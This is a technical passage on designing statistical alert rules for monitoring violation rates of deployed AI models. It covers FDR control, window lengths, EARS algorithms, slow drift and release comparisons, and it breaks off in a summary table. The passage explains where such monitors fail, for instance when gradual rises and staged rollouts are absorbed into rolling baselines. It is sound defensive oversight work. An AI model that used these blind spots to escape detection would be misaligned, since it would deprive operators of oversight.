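Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An operator may care more about the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected proportion of alerts that are false. The usual way to control it uses p-values. Here, a day's p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as that day's if nothing has changed. If the expected count is 20, the p-value is 0.034 for a day with 29 violations and 0.00005 for a day with 40.

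The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th value is no more than rq/N, where q is the target FDR. It then raises an alert for the categories with the r smallest p-values. With 20 categories and q = 5%, if only one category's rate rises, it needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, the same as under Bonferroni at 5%. If four rates rise together, a p-value of 0.01 is enough for each. The procedure therefore helps most when many rates change at once, as can happen after a model release.

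However, if an operator repeats the procedure every day with q = 5%, more than 5% of the year's alerts may be false. On a day when nothing has changed, every alert is false, and the chance of at least one is up to 5%. That could mean a false alarm every 20 days on average. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) makes the related criticism that schemes of this kind don't directly give users the ARL0.

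*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a detector with a finite ARL0 cannot also guarantee a low FDR. Such a detector will eventually raise an alert even if nothing ever changes, and all the alerts raised at that moment are false. An operator who investigates at the first alert can therefore face an FDR of 100%.

They also simulated 100 data streams over 400 periods. One method they tested, from *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012), applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately in each period. With a 5% target and no real changes, 91% of runs produced a false report. When half the streams changed at period 101, an average of 62% of the streams flagged in the first report were false alarms, largely because many of these reports came before the change.

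Dandapanthula and Ramdas's remedy is to divide the error target by the length of monitoring, here 5% by 400. They applied this to charts that accumulate evidence, and measured how long each version took to identify 80% of the changed streams:

| Adjustment for the number of streams | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
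| None | 97% | 61 periods | 68 periods |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3% | 85 periods | 77 periods |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 periods | 112 periods |

Benjamini–Hochberg was faster than Bonferroni in both cases, and its advantage grew when more streams changed.

Other methods try to control the FDR over an unlimited series of checks. Halme and Koivunen describe charts whose thresholds rise over time, which can make a late change very slow to detect. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, found a similar problem in methods that use up a limited amount of error probability as they test and regain some with each alert. If nothing triggers for a long time, the p-value needed for an alert falls toward zero and the detector effectively stops working. Their version gradually reduces the weight of old decisions, which keeps the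 required p-value from falling below a fixed minimum. A threshold that tightens during quiet months seems a bad tradeoff for a safety monitor, since a serious problem may well follow a long period without one.

### Charts built from p-values

An operator can also chart the p-values and raise an alert whenever one is α or less. This puts every day's result on the same scale, whether the violation is common or rare and however many turns were graded that day.

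The ARL0 of such a chart depends on how the days are related. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, proved two lower bounds. Both require valid p-values, meaning that when nothing has changed, the chance of a value of α or less is at most α. Exact Poisson p-values meet this condition if the counts really are Poisson with a known mean. If the chance stays at or below α regardless of what happened on earlier days, ARL0 is at least 1/α. With no assumption about how the days are related,

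ARL0 ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2

For α = 0.00135, the two bounds are 741 checks and 371.

The proof of the weaker bound is short. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first m checks is at most the sum of the individual chances, mα, so the chance of none is at least 1 − mα. Adding the values of 1 − mα from m = 0 until they reach zero gives the bound.

Dependence can halve the average wait for the first false alarm. If false alarms came exactly every 741 days and monitoring started at a random point in the cycle, each day would have a 1-in-741 chance of a false alarm, but the average wait would be only 371 days.

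Dependence in real data may cause fewer false alarms than the worst case. Nguyen and Wang simulated data in which each value was correlated with the one before, using α = 0.01. The average wait before a false alarm was 85 checks with a correlation of 0.1 and 120 with a correlation of 0.5, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. Each average comes from only 100 runs, with standard errors of 8 and 14, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

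The guarantee fails if the p-values are wrong. When the rate varies more from day to day than a Poisson distribution allows, Poisson p-values are too small, and false alarms can be far more frequent than either bound implies.

For several measures at once, Nguyen and Wang's chart raises an alert when the smallest of d p-values is at most α/d, as under Bonferroni. Holm's procedure then identifies which measures have changed. It compares the smallest p-value with α/d, the next with α/(d − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This can identify more measures than Bonferroni without raising the chance of a false identification on that check.

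### Choosing k from a false alarm budget

Dependence between checks affects how long the operator waits for the first false alarm, but not the expected number per month. That number is the sum of the false-alarm probabilities for all the checks, even if the categories overlap or one day resembles the next. A monthly budget for false alarms is therefore a convenient place to start.

1. Decide how many false alarms a month the team can investigate without starting to ignore them.
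2. Count the checks in a month, including every category, region and time interval.
3. Divide the first number by the second to get α. Serious categories can have a larger share of the budget, as long as the total stays the same.
4. For each category, find the smallest count whose exact false alarm probability is no more than α, and choose a k that puts the limit just below it.
5. Work out the average wait for the smallest rise that matters. If it is too long, grade more turns, make fewer checks or accept more false alarms.

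Suppose a team can accept one false alarm a month across 20 categories, each with an expected count of 20 violations a day. It runs a daily check for sustained rises and an hourly check for sudden spikes, and allows each type half a false alarm a month. There are 600 daily checks a month, so α is 0.5/600, or 0.00083. The exact limit triggers an alert at 36 violations in a day, which corresponds to a k of about 3.4. There are 14,400 hourly checks a month, so α is 0.000035. The expected count is 0.83 an hour, and the exact limit triggers an alert at 7, which requires a k of about 6. The normal distribution would give a k of 3.1 for the daily check and 4.0 for the hourly one.

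The expected total is 0.87 false alarms a month, slightly under budget because the limits must be whole numbers. The two checks catch different problems. If a category's rate doubles, the daily check takes 1.3 days on average to raise an alert, while the hourly check would take 25 days. If the rate rises tenfold, the hourly check takes 1.4 hours on average.

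## Choosing the window length

The false alarm rates so far apply when the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation of the violation rate. A rolling baseline only estimates them from the last w days. With a short window the estimates are poor, which makes false alarms much more common. A new rise in violations also enters a short baseline within days and raises the alert limit, so the rule may never detect it. Longer windows reduce both problems, but they take longer to fill, and an old incident stays in them longer.

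### What a short baseline costs

Call (x_t − m_t)/s_t the score. The k-sigma rule raises an alert when the score is above k.

Two estimation errors affect the score. First, the baseline mean has noise of its own, which adds to today's noise. If σ is the true standard deviation of the daily rate, the difference x_t − m_t has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/w), which for seven days is 7% more than σ. Second, s_t is only an estimate of σ, and with seven days it is often far too low or too high. If the daily rates are independent and normally distributed, the quantity

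(x_t − m_t) / (s_t √(1 + 1/w))

follows a t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the tails get heavier as w gets smaller.

For a seven-day window, a score above 3 corresponds to a t value above 3/√(8/7), or 2.81. With six degrees of freedom, this has a 0.0155 chance of happening each day, so a false alarm occurs about every 65 days. With a 28-day window, the daily chance falls to 0.0033, or about one false alarm every 306 days. If the baseline were known, there would be one every 741 days.

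Most of the extra false alarms come from error in estimating the standard deviation. If the operator knew σ and estimated only the mean from seven days of data, false alarms would occur about once every 400 days.

The operator can restore the intended frequency of false alarms by setting k to the t value with the desired tail probability, multiplied by √(1 + 1/w). The table gives this k for one false alarm in 741 days, along with the chance that the rule then catches a jump of four standard deviations on its first day.

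| Window | k needed | Chance of catching a four-sigma jump on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.24 | 29% |
| 14 days | 3.82 | 58% |
| 28 days | 3.36 | 73% |
| 56 days | 3.17 | 79% |
| Known baseline | 3.00 | 84% |

With k left at 3, the seven-day rule would catch this jump about 80% of the time, but it would also give five or six false alarms a year in each category. Correcting k removes those false alarms but also most of the rule's ability to detect the jump.

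Gangnon and Bellazzini (2008) tested this correction on disease counts in *Choice of Baseline Period for Limited Baseline Aberration Detection Methods*. They took the square root of each daily count, so that the normal distribution would fit better, and then used the t-based threshold. In their simulations, false alarms stayed at or below their target of 5% a day. When they added an outbreak averaging five cases to a background of 2.3 cases a day, the method detected it 54% of the time with a 7-day baseline, 63% with 14 days and 67% with 28.

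Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added extra cases to real records from several hundred US clinics and emergency departments. They adjusted the thresholds so that every version of the rule raised an alert on 1% of days. For emergency departments, detection rose from 50% with a 7-day baseline to 59% with 14 days and 63% with 28. The improvement came from a steadier standard deviation, which agrees with the calculation above. Lengthening the baseline didn't make the estimated mean any more accurate.

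### Quiet weeks and noisy weeks

One false alarm in 65 days is an average over all possible baselines, and the rate varies widely between them. About one seven-day window in ten has a standard deviation below 0.61 times the true value, and another one in ten has one above 1.33 times. In the running example, with a mean of exactly 20, these give alert limits of 28 and 38. Under the normal distribution, the daily chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 29 with the first limit and 1 in 31,000 with the second.

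Consecutive seven-day windows share six of their seven days, so an unusually low limit tends to last for several days. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) note in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* that any method using past data in this way produces scores that are related from one day to the next, even if the data are not. The first false alarm is therefore likely to come sooner if an operator turns on the alerts after a quiet week than after a noisy one.

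A rolling baseline at least replaces a bad estimate within w days. If the operator estimates the baseline once and keeps it, the error lasts as long as the chart is in use. Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* that a chart with estimated limits can have different run lengths from the same chart designed with known values.

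Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, measured the difference by simulation. With known upper and lower three-sigma limits, ARL0 and the standard deviation of the wait are both about 370 checks. When Quesenberry estimated the limits from 100 single measurements, ARL0 rose to 574 and the standard deviation to 1,217. A small number of charts with very wide limits raised the average, while many others gave false alarms early. Quesenberry recommends at least 300 measurements for this kind of chart. Some methods may need more. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that the ARL0 of a chart that accumulates evidence still varied substantially from one baseline of 1,000 measurements to another.

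Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, argue that ARL is a confusing measure when the limits are estimates, and prefer the rate of false signals. That rate is also more useful to a team that caps its false alarms per month, and the t distribution gives it directly. The intervals of 65 and 306 days are long-run averages based on this rate, not predictions of when the first false alarm will occur.

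### How a rise hides itself

Suppose the violation rate jumps by δ and stays at the new level. The score is highest on the first day, when the baseline window contains only data from before the jump. After j days, the window holds w − j days from before the jump and j days from after it.

The baseline mean has then risen by jδ/w. The standard deviation rises too, because the window now mixes two levels. The shifted days lie δ(1 − j/w) above the new mean and the others lie δj/w below it. Squaring these distances, adding them up over the window and dividing by w − 1 gives the extra variance, so the expected variance is

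σ² + δ² · j(w − j) / (w(w − 1))

The jump therefore raises the limit by raising both the mean and the standard deviation. The increase in the standard deviation usually has the larger effect at first, because the rule multiplies it by 3. The next table shows a jump from 20 violations a day to 38, about four standard deviations, with a seven-day window. It leaves out the small increase in Poisson noise at the higher rate.

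| Day of the rise | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Alert limit | Score for 38 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 33.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 9.9 | 54.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 59.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30.3 | 10.6 | 62.1 | 0.7 |

The score falls by more than half overnight even though the AI system has not improved. By the fifth day, the violation rate would have to triple from its original level to trigger an alert.

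As δ grows, the day-two score approaches (w − 1)/√w, which is only 2.27 for a seven-day window. A seven-day, three-sigma rule can therefore catch a very large, sustained jump essentially only on its first day. Such a jump can trigger a second alert only if the window is at least 11 days long. With a 28-day window, the four-sigma jump in the table would still score 3.1 on day two and 2.6 on day three.

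*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves that when limits for groups of AI agents are set from a rolling window of w periods, the chance of an alert returns to exactly the false alarm rate once w periods have passed since a lasting shift. By then, all the data in the window comes from the new level, so the rule has nothing older to compare it with. Adding up the scores over several days doesn't solve this, because the scores also return to normal. A rate that climbs gradually can go unnoticed from the start.

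Moving windows have the same weakness when used to monitor social and communication networks. *Monitoring dynamic networks* (2019) describes a moving-window method in which a significant change becomes almost impossible to detect unless it is caught nearly at once. *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring* (2016) still considers a moving window more reasonable than the alternative it discusses, because networks change naturally, but it warns that the window will stop signaling while an anomaly continues. Silence after a single alert is therefore not evidence of recovery, and the alert should stay open until someone has compared the current rate with the rate before the rise.

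### The EARS algorithms

The best-documented seven-day rules come from EARS, the Early Aberration Reporting System of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The bioterrorism preparedness and response Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS)* (Hutwagner, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) describes the system, which flags unusual rises in daily counts of symptoms or diagnoses. Most earlier methods needed at least five years of data, but after the anthrax letters of 2001, health departments wanted a method they could start using within about a week. EARS also suited temporary monitoring at events such as the Olympics, where little history exists. An operator launching a new AI product has a similar lack of past data.

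EARS has three algorithms. In the notation used here, with x_t now standing for the day's count, they are as follows:

| Algorithm | Days in the baseline | Statistic | Alert when |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | t − 7 to t − 1 | C1(t) = (x_t − mean)/standard deviation | C1(t) > 3 |
| C2 | t − 9 to t − 3 | C2(t) = (x_t − mean)/standard deviation | C2(t) > 3 |
| C3 | The C2 baseline for each day | Sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over days t, t − 1 and t − 2 | C3(t) > 2 |

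C1 is the k-sigma rule with w = 7 and k = 3. C2 leaves out the two most recent days from the baseline. C3 adds up the amounts by which the C2 scores exceed 1 over three days and raises an alert if the total is above 2. C2 scores of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 therefore raise an alert, because 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, even though none of the days would have done so alone.

Some descriptions of EARS give a threshold of 2 for C1 and C2 instead of 3, but the rule is the same. *R code for Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) and negative binomial cusum*, a supplement to *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, subtracts one standard deviation before calculating the score, so a value of 2 there corresponds to three standard deviations above the mean. Unlike the usual formulas, the code replaces the standard deviation with 0.2 when all seven counts are equal, to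 avoid dividing by zero, and for C3 it ignores earlier days whose scores had already crossed the threshold.

None of the three algorithms corrects for the small baseline. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, note that EARS doesn't compute a proper prediction interval, a range that allows for the error in the estimated mean and standard deviation. The 65-day figure therefore applies to C1 on ideal data. It also applies to C2, because the two days C2 leaves out make no difference if the days are independent. On simulated data with weekday and seasonal patterns but no outbreaks, Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, found that C1 and C2 each raised an alert on 2.8% of days, or about one day in 36.

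Later users have often lengthened the baseline. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a study of a national system in Brazil, applied C1 and C2 to weekly counts with baselines of 8 and 12 weeks.

### Keeping a rise out of the baseline

C2 leaves a two-day guard gap between the baseline and the day being tested. Tokars and colleagues describe this as standard practice for C2, meant to keep the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. With a gap of g days, the rule compares each of the first g + 1 days of a rise with a baseline from before the rise began. Under C2, the four-sigma jump would keep its expected score of about 4 for three days, instead of falling to 1.9 on the second day.

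Fricker and colleagues saw the effect in simulated outbreaks. Among large outbreaks, C1 missed a greater share of the long ones than of the shorter ones, because undetected cases entered the baseline and raised the alert limit. The two-day gap prevented much of this.

A guard gap has only minor drawbacks. The rule starts g days later, incidents leave the baseline later, and the baseline is slightly older, which matters only if the normal rate is changing. A two-day gap may be too short for an AI operator whose team doesn't read alerts at weekends or whose labels arrive a day late. It seems sensible to make the gap at least as long as the team normally needs to investigate an alert.

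Another remedy is to leave days that raised alerts out of the baseline. This keeps a detected incident from inflating later limits, however long it lasts, but a rise that didn't trigger an alert still inflates them. It also biases the limit downward. After a quiet week the limit is too low, so ordinary high days trigger false alarms, and removing those days keeps the limit too low. If the rate has risen permanently for a harmless reason, every new day triggers an alert and is left out of the baseline, so the alerts never stop. To limit both problems, the operator can remove only days on which an investigation confirmed an incident, and set a date for reviewing whether the new level has become normal.

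Estimates based on the median require no decision about individual days. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data. A single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) shows that with seven values, the median and the MAD both stay within bounds even if three of the values are arbitrarily wrong.

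The seven-day baseline from the first section (18, 23, 16, 21, 25, 14 and 23) has a median of 21 and a MAD of 4.4, close to the ordinary standard deviation of 4.1. If the next day has 38 violations, that 38 replaces the 18 in the window used for the day after. The ordinary three-sigma limit then rises from 32 to 46, so a second day with 38 violations would not raise an alert. It would raise an alert under the limit based on the median and MAD, which are now 23 and 3.0 and give a limit of 32.

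The MAD's fall from 4.4 to 3.0 just after an unusually high day also shows how unstable it is with seven values. In large samples, estimating the standard deviation with the MAD takes about 2.7 times as many days as the usual formula for the same precision. The MAD is also too small on average in short windows, by about an eighth for seven days according to the bias formula from Park and colleagues, compared with 4% for the ordinary standard deviation. An operator can divide by a correction factor, but still needs to find k by simulation because the t distribution no longer applies. The MAD doesn't work for rare violations. If most days in the window have no violations, the median and the MAD are both zero, so a single violation raises an alert.

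The last remedy is to calculate the standard deviation from the baseline mean, as in the earlier limit for incomplete days, instead of estimating it from the daily rates. With m as the baseline violation rate, written as a fraction, n as the number of turns graded today and N as the total in the baseline, the binomial standard deviation of the difference between today's rate and the baseline is

√[ m(1 − m)(1/n + 1/N) ]

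The 1/N term allows for the error in the baseline mean. Quiet and noisy weeks no longer move the limit much, and the false alarm rate is nearly what it would be if the baseline were known. Masking is also far weaker, because one high day raises only the mean. On the second day of the jump to 38, the limit would be 37.8 instead of 47.0, so 38 violations would still trigger an alert, though barely.

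Like the Poisson limits, the binomial limit is too low if the true rate also varies from day to day. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 times the binomial figure, k = 3 gives the rate expected at k = 2, about one false alarm every 44 days.

One compromise is to use the larger of the binomial and empirical standard deviations. The binomial value then sets a floor, so a quiet week can't produce a very low limit. Tokars and colleagues tested a cruder floor by raising the minimum standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0. Detection in military clinics rose from 41% to 52%, with alerts on the same share of days. But a floor doesn't prevent masking, because a rise in the violation rate inflates the empirical standard deviation, which the rule then uses. The floor therefore works best with a guard gap.

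### Comparing four windows

The next table shows the plain rule, with k = 3 and no guard gap, at four window lengths. The third column gives the number of days on which a very large, sustained jump can still trigger an alert. The last column shows the effect of a past one-day incident with 60 violations in the running example, where the normal limit is 33.

| Window | Average interval between false alarms | Days on which a very large jump can trigger | First day of use | Limit after a one-day incident |
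|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 65 days | 1 | Day 8 | 73, for 7 days |
| 14 days | 161 days | 2 | Day 15 | 58, for 14 days |
| 28 days | 306 days | 3 | Day 29 | 48, for 28 days |
| 56 days | 458 days | 6 | Day 57 | 42, for 56 days |

An incident leaves a short window sooner, but it distorts the limit much more while it is in the baseline. With any of the four windows, if the violation rate doubled to 40, the count on a typical day would stay below the limit until the incident had left the baseline. Salmon and colleagues show the same effect in German data on salmonella infections. After a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, the C1 limit was so high that a smaller outbreak would have gone undetected. Removing a confirmed incident from the baseline is therefore worthwhile whatever the window length.

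The best length also depends on how quickly the normal rate changes. Fricker and colleagues fitted trend lines to simulated disease counts, some with strong seasonal cycles, and looked for the shortest history that gave nearly the best predictions. Without weekday effects, that history was 15 to 40 days long. These results and the false alarm figures both support a window of about four weeks rather than one, although AI traffic may change faster than disease rates, particularly around model releases. Using whole weeks also gives each weekday equal weight in the baseline.

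For a system with enough history, a reasonable starting point is a 28-day window with a guard gap of a few days, a binomial floor and k = 3.36. For a new system, the operator can begin after seven days with k = 5.24, then lengthen the window a day at a time and lower k as it grows. The rule will catch only large jumps until the window is long enough, so people should read more of the flagged replies until then.

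## Slow drift and model releases

A longer window and a guard gap give the k-sigma rule more days to catch a sudden jump. They help much less with drift, where the rate rises a little every day, because the baseline rises with it. A new model version may cause a jump on a date the operator knows in advance, but within w days the rolling baseline contains only the new level. To catch either kind of change reliably, the operator needs to compare the rate with a fixed reference.

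### Why a steady rise never reaches the limit

Suppose the rate climbs in a straight line by b violations a day, with no noise at all. The days in the window are (w + 1)/2 days old on average, so today's rate exceeds the baseline mean by

x_t − m_t = b(w + 1)/2

The rates in the window are evenly spaced, b apart. Their squared distances from the mean add up to b²w(w² − 1)/12, and dividing by w − 1 and taking the square root gives

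s_t = b√[ w(w + 1)/12 ]

The score is the first quantity divided by the second:

(x_t − m_t)/s_t = √[ 3(w + 1)/w ]

Once the rise fills the window, the score doesn't depend on the slope b. A steeper rise puts today's rate further above the past average, but it spreads out the past rates by the same factor. The score is 1.85 for a seven-day window and 1.76 for a 28-day window, so a three-sigma rule never raises an alert.

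Compounding growth gives a somewhat higher score, but with a seven-day window and no noise, the rate would have to grow by about 40% a day for the score to pass 3.

A guard gap of g days makes the baseline older and adds bg to the difference. With a two-day gap, the seven-day score rises only to 2.78, which is still below k = 3. A three-day gap would raise it to 3.24, but k = 3 gives too many false alarms with a seven-day window. With the corrected k of 5.24, the gap would have to be eight days to trigger an alert. With a 28-day window and k = 3.36, it would have to be 14 days.

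### What noise changes

Real counts also vary by chance, which increases the standard deviation and lowers the typical score further. The next table uses the running example, with the noise held at its starting level of 4.47.

| Daily rise in violations | Time to double from 20 | Typical score, 7-day window | Typical score, 28-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 60 days | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 20 days | 0.8 | 1.5 |
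| 3 | 7 days | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Any, without noise | – | 1.85 | 1.76 |

The longer window does better on the slow rises because its baseline is older. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting when a classifier's data have changed, describes the same trade-off, in which small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

Noise can still trigger an occasional alert by chance. If the rate doubles over 60 days, the seven-day, three-sigma rule raises about 1.4 alerts on average during that time, compared with 0.9 if the rate had stayed constant, so the engineer on duty has almost no way to tell the difference. Unusually, grading more turns makes the rule worse here, because it reduces noise, which moves the score closer to 1.85 and makes a chance alert less likely.

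Using the binomial standard deviation removes this problem, because the spread of past rates no longer affects the limit. The score then grows with the slope, and more data helps. But the baseline mean still follows the drift. At 100,000 graded turns a day with a seven-day window, the expected daily count reaches the three-sigma limit only if it rises by about 4.6 violations each day, which doubles it in under five days. With a 28-day window, it has to rise by about 1.2 each day, which doubles it in a little over two weeks. The 60-day doubling stays far below the limit with either window.

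### Comparing with a fixed reference

A fixed reference is a baseline that the operator estimates once and then holds constant. In the running example, with the reference at 20 and the limit at 33.4, the 60-day doubling triggers an alert after about 20 days on average, when the true rate is near 27. Comparing weekly totals works better still. The expected total is 140, so the three-sigma limit is 175.5. The average wait is again about three weeks, but false alarms fall from about one a year to one in ten years. (If the reference itself comes from only 28 days of data, the limit should be 180 to allow for the error in it.)

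Even with a fixed reference, a chart takes many checks to detect a very slow drift. R Documentation's *xDewma.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces figures from 1991 for three charts with an ARL0 of 500 checks. When the mean drifted by 0.0001 standard deviations per check, the average wait for an alert fell only to 482, 460 and 424 checks. This delay is harmless in itself, because the mean had drifted less than a twentieth of a standard deviation by then.

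Drift can also cause harm before detectors have enough data to catch it. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and tested detectors that compared the robots' prediction errors with a baseline from before the corruption began. The detectors almost never raised an alert below a certain drift rate and almost always did slightly above it. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so the detectors might have caught some of the missed cases in longer runs. But at one setting, one fragile robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed.

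The main drawback of a fixed reference is that it also raises alerts for harmless changes. Helm and colleagues show this with five simulated AI agents that learned from each other. The agents answered 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. The researchers reduced the group's behavior at each step to a single number and set three-sigma limits on it. When the limits were calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then fixed, the number later drifted below the lower limit repeatedly, although the agents were only learning the new answers. When the limits came from a rolling window of 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them. The researchers calculated the whole series at once, including later steps, so this wasn't a test of live monitoring.

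The rolling limits have the weakness described in the previous section, because a lasting shift becomes part of their baseline after w steps. By the same reasoning, a deliberate change that is gradual enough also becomes part of the baseline.

The proof that rolling limits absorb a lasting shift assumes that normal values are independent and identically distributed, and that a shift moves their distribution without changing its shape. If a shift also changes the spread, the alert rate afterwards may differ from the false alarm rate. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't hold even in their own simulations. They conclude that fixed limits flag legitimate learning and that rolling limits miss slow harmful change. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor can avoid both faults against every adversary. An operator also has information that a chart of one number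 lacks. For example, reading the flagged replies may show whether a change is harmless.

An operator can reduce harmless alerts by ignoring changes below a minimum size. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026), which describes a software package for finding changepoints, demonstrates this on simulated data with a slowly varying background and a few short anomalies. With a fixed reference and no minimum, the detector reacted to the background. When the minimum was larger than the background's swings, it found only the anomalies. For a violation rate, the operator could decide that changes of less than, say, 15% don't need an investigation. However, a slow harmful rise would then trigger no alert until it passed that size.

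### Model releases

Unlike drift, a release has a known date, so the operator doesn't have to search for a change and only needs to measure its size. The change can be considerable, as the table shows for four successive ChatGPT models. It lists the production rates that Williams and colleagues measured, in violations per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
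| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The violation rate for hate more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the rate for extremism rose about twentyfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The twentyfold estimate is very uncertain, because a rate as low as 0.1 can come from only one or two cases. Some rates also rose while others fell in the same release, so a single total for all categories would hide much of the change.

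Suppose an operator has the hate rates in the table and grades 100,000 turns a day. With a seven-day baseline, the limit just before the release of GPT-5.4 is about 30, so the first day's 39 violations trigger an alert. The same count on the second day doesn't trigger one, as with the earlier jump from 20 to 38. If nobody acts on the first alert, then a week after the release the baseline contains only data from the new model, with its doubled rate, and the limit has settled near 58, almost twice its old value.

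Many operators release a new version to a growing share of users. This limits the harm from a bad version but turns a sudden jump in the violation rate into slow drift. If the new model's share of traffic grew evenly from zero to 100% over two weeks, the combined hate rate would climb by about 1.5 violations a day, and the typical seven-day score would be only about 1. The operator can avoid this by recording which version produced each graded turn and keeping a separate series for each version.

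### Comparing the old and new versions

When each model version has its own series, a two-sample test can compare them. For example, 100,000 graded turns from each might contain 18 hate violations for the old model and 39 for the new one. If the true rates were equal, each of the 57 violations would be equally likely to come from either model. The new model would be expected to have 28.5 of them, with a standard deviation of √(57 × ½ × ½), or 3.8. The observed 39 is 2.8 standard deviations higher, and chance alone would give 39 or more about 0.4% of the time.

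More data from the old model makes the test stronger, and this data usually exists already. If n₀ turns come from the old model and n₁ from the new one, and both have the same violation rate, the new model's expected share of the violations is n₁/(n₀ + n₁). A week of old data has 700,000 turns and 125 violations, and the new model's 39 violations bring the total to 164. The new model should have an eighth of these, or 20.5, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so 39 is now 4.4 standard deviations above the expected count.

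Detecting smaller changes takes much more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 20 to 40, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator needs about a day and a half of data from each version. Detecting a rise to 30 takes five days of data from each, and a rise to 25 takes 18 days. The 1% threshold is reasonable for a test that the operator runs once per release and category, but it would be far too loose for a daily alert.

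OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a pre-release comparison of this kind. OpenAI replayed past conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and compared the two simulated rates so that errors in the simulation would largely cancel. It used Fisher's exact test, which follows the same reasoning as the calculation above, with a significance level of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories. At that level, up to one in ten unchanged categories will appear to have changed. The test found significant changes in two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell by about 40%.

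A difference between versions isn't always due to the model. Williams and colleagues found that in the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between neighboring models, although the largest changes were between models. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from updates to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, so operators should record prompt and safeguard updates as change dates too. The cleanest comparison randomly assigns users to the old and new versions over the same days, so that news events and changes in the mix of users affect both equally.

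### When small increases add up

Comparing each release only with the previous one is a form of rolling baseline. Five successive 15% increases double a rate, but each one is hard to detect. The test above would need about 48 days of data from each version to detect a rise from 20 to 23. The rate of sexual content in ChatGPT rose by 67% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and by another 24% with GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.2 would show the modest 24% rise, although the rate had more than doubled since GPT-5.1.

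Comparing current rates with a fixed reference shows the total drift, provided the operator still has comparable measurements. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 report that it couldn't fairly check that report's forecasts against production rates. An operator can keep measurements comparable by saving turns from the reference period to regrade later.

A fixed reference shows how far the rate has moved, but not whether it is too high. To judge that, the operator can set an absolute ceiling, which is a limit based on the harm involved rather than on past data. OpenAI applied this kind of standard to the 40% rise in sexual content. It concluded that the absolute rate was still low, that the model met its "safety bar" and that the increase didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

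The ceiling should apply to the rate after correction for grader errors, because it is a limit on the true rate. The rate should also be measured over a period long enough that chance has little effect on the result. At 700,000 turns a week, with a ceiling of 30 per 100,000 and a true rate of 20, a daily rate would exceed the ceiling about once in ten weeks, while a weekly rate would almost never do so. The operator also has to decide how to treat a measured rate that is too close to the ceiling to show whether the true rate is below it. A true rate of exactly 30 gives an average of 210 violations a week. If the operator wants to be about 95% sure that the true rate is below the ceiling, the week's count must be no higher than 185, or 26.4 per 100,000. These figures do not include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, which can be larger than the sampling noise.

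### Combining the checks

Each check covers a weakness of the others, so it makes sense to run all three.

| Check | What it compares | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling rule | Today's count with the past 28 days, after a guard gap | Sudden jumps |
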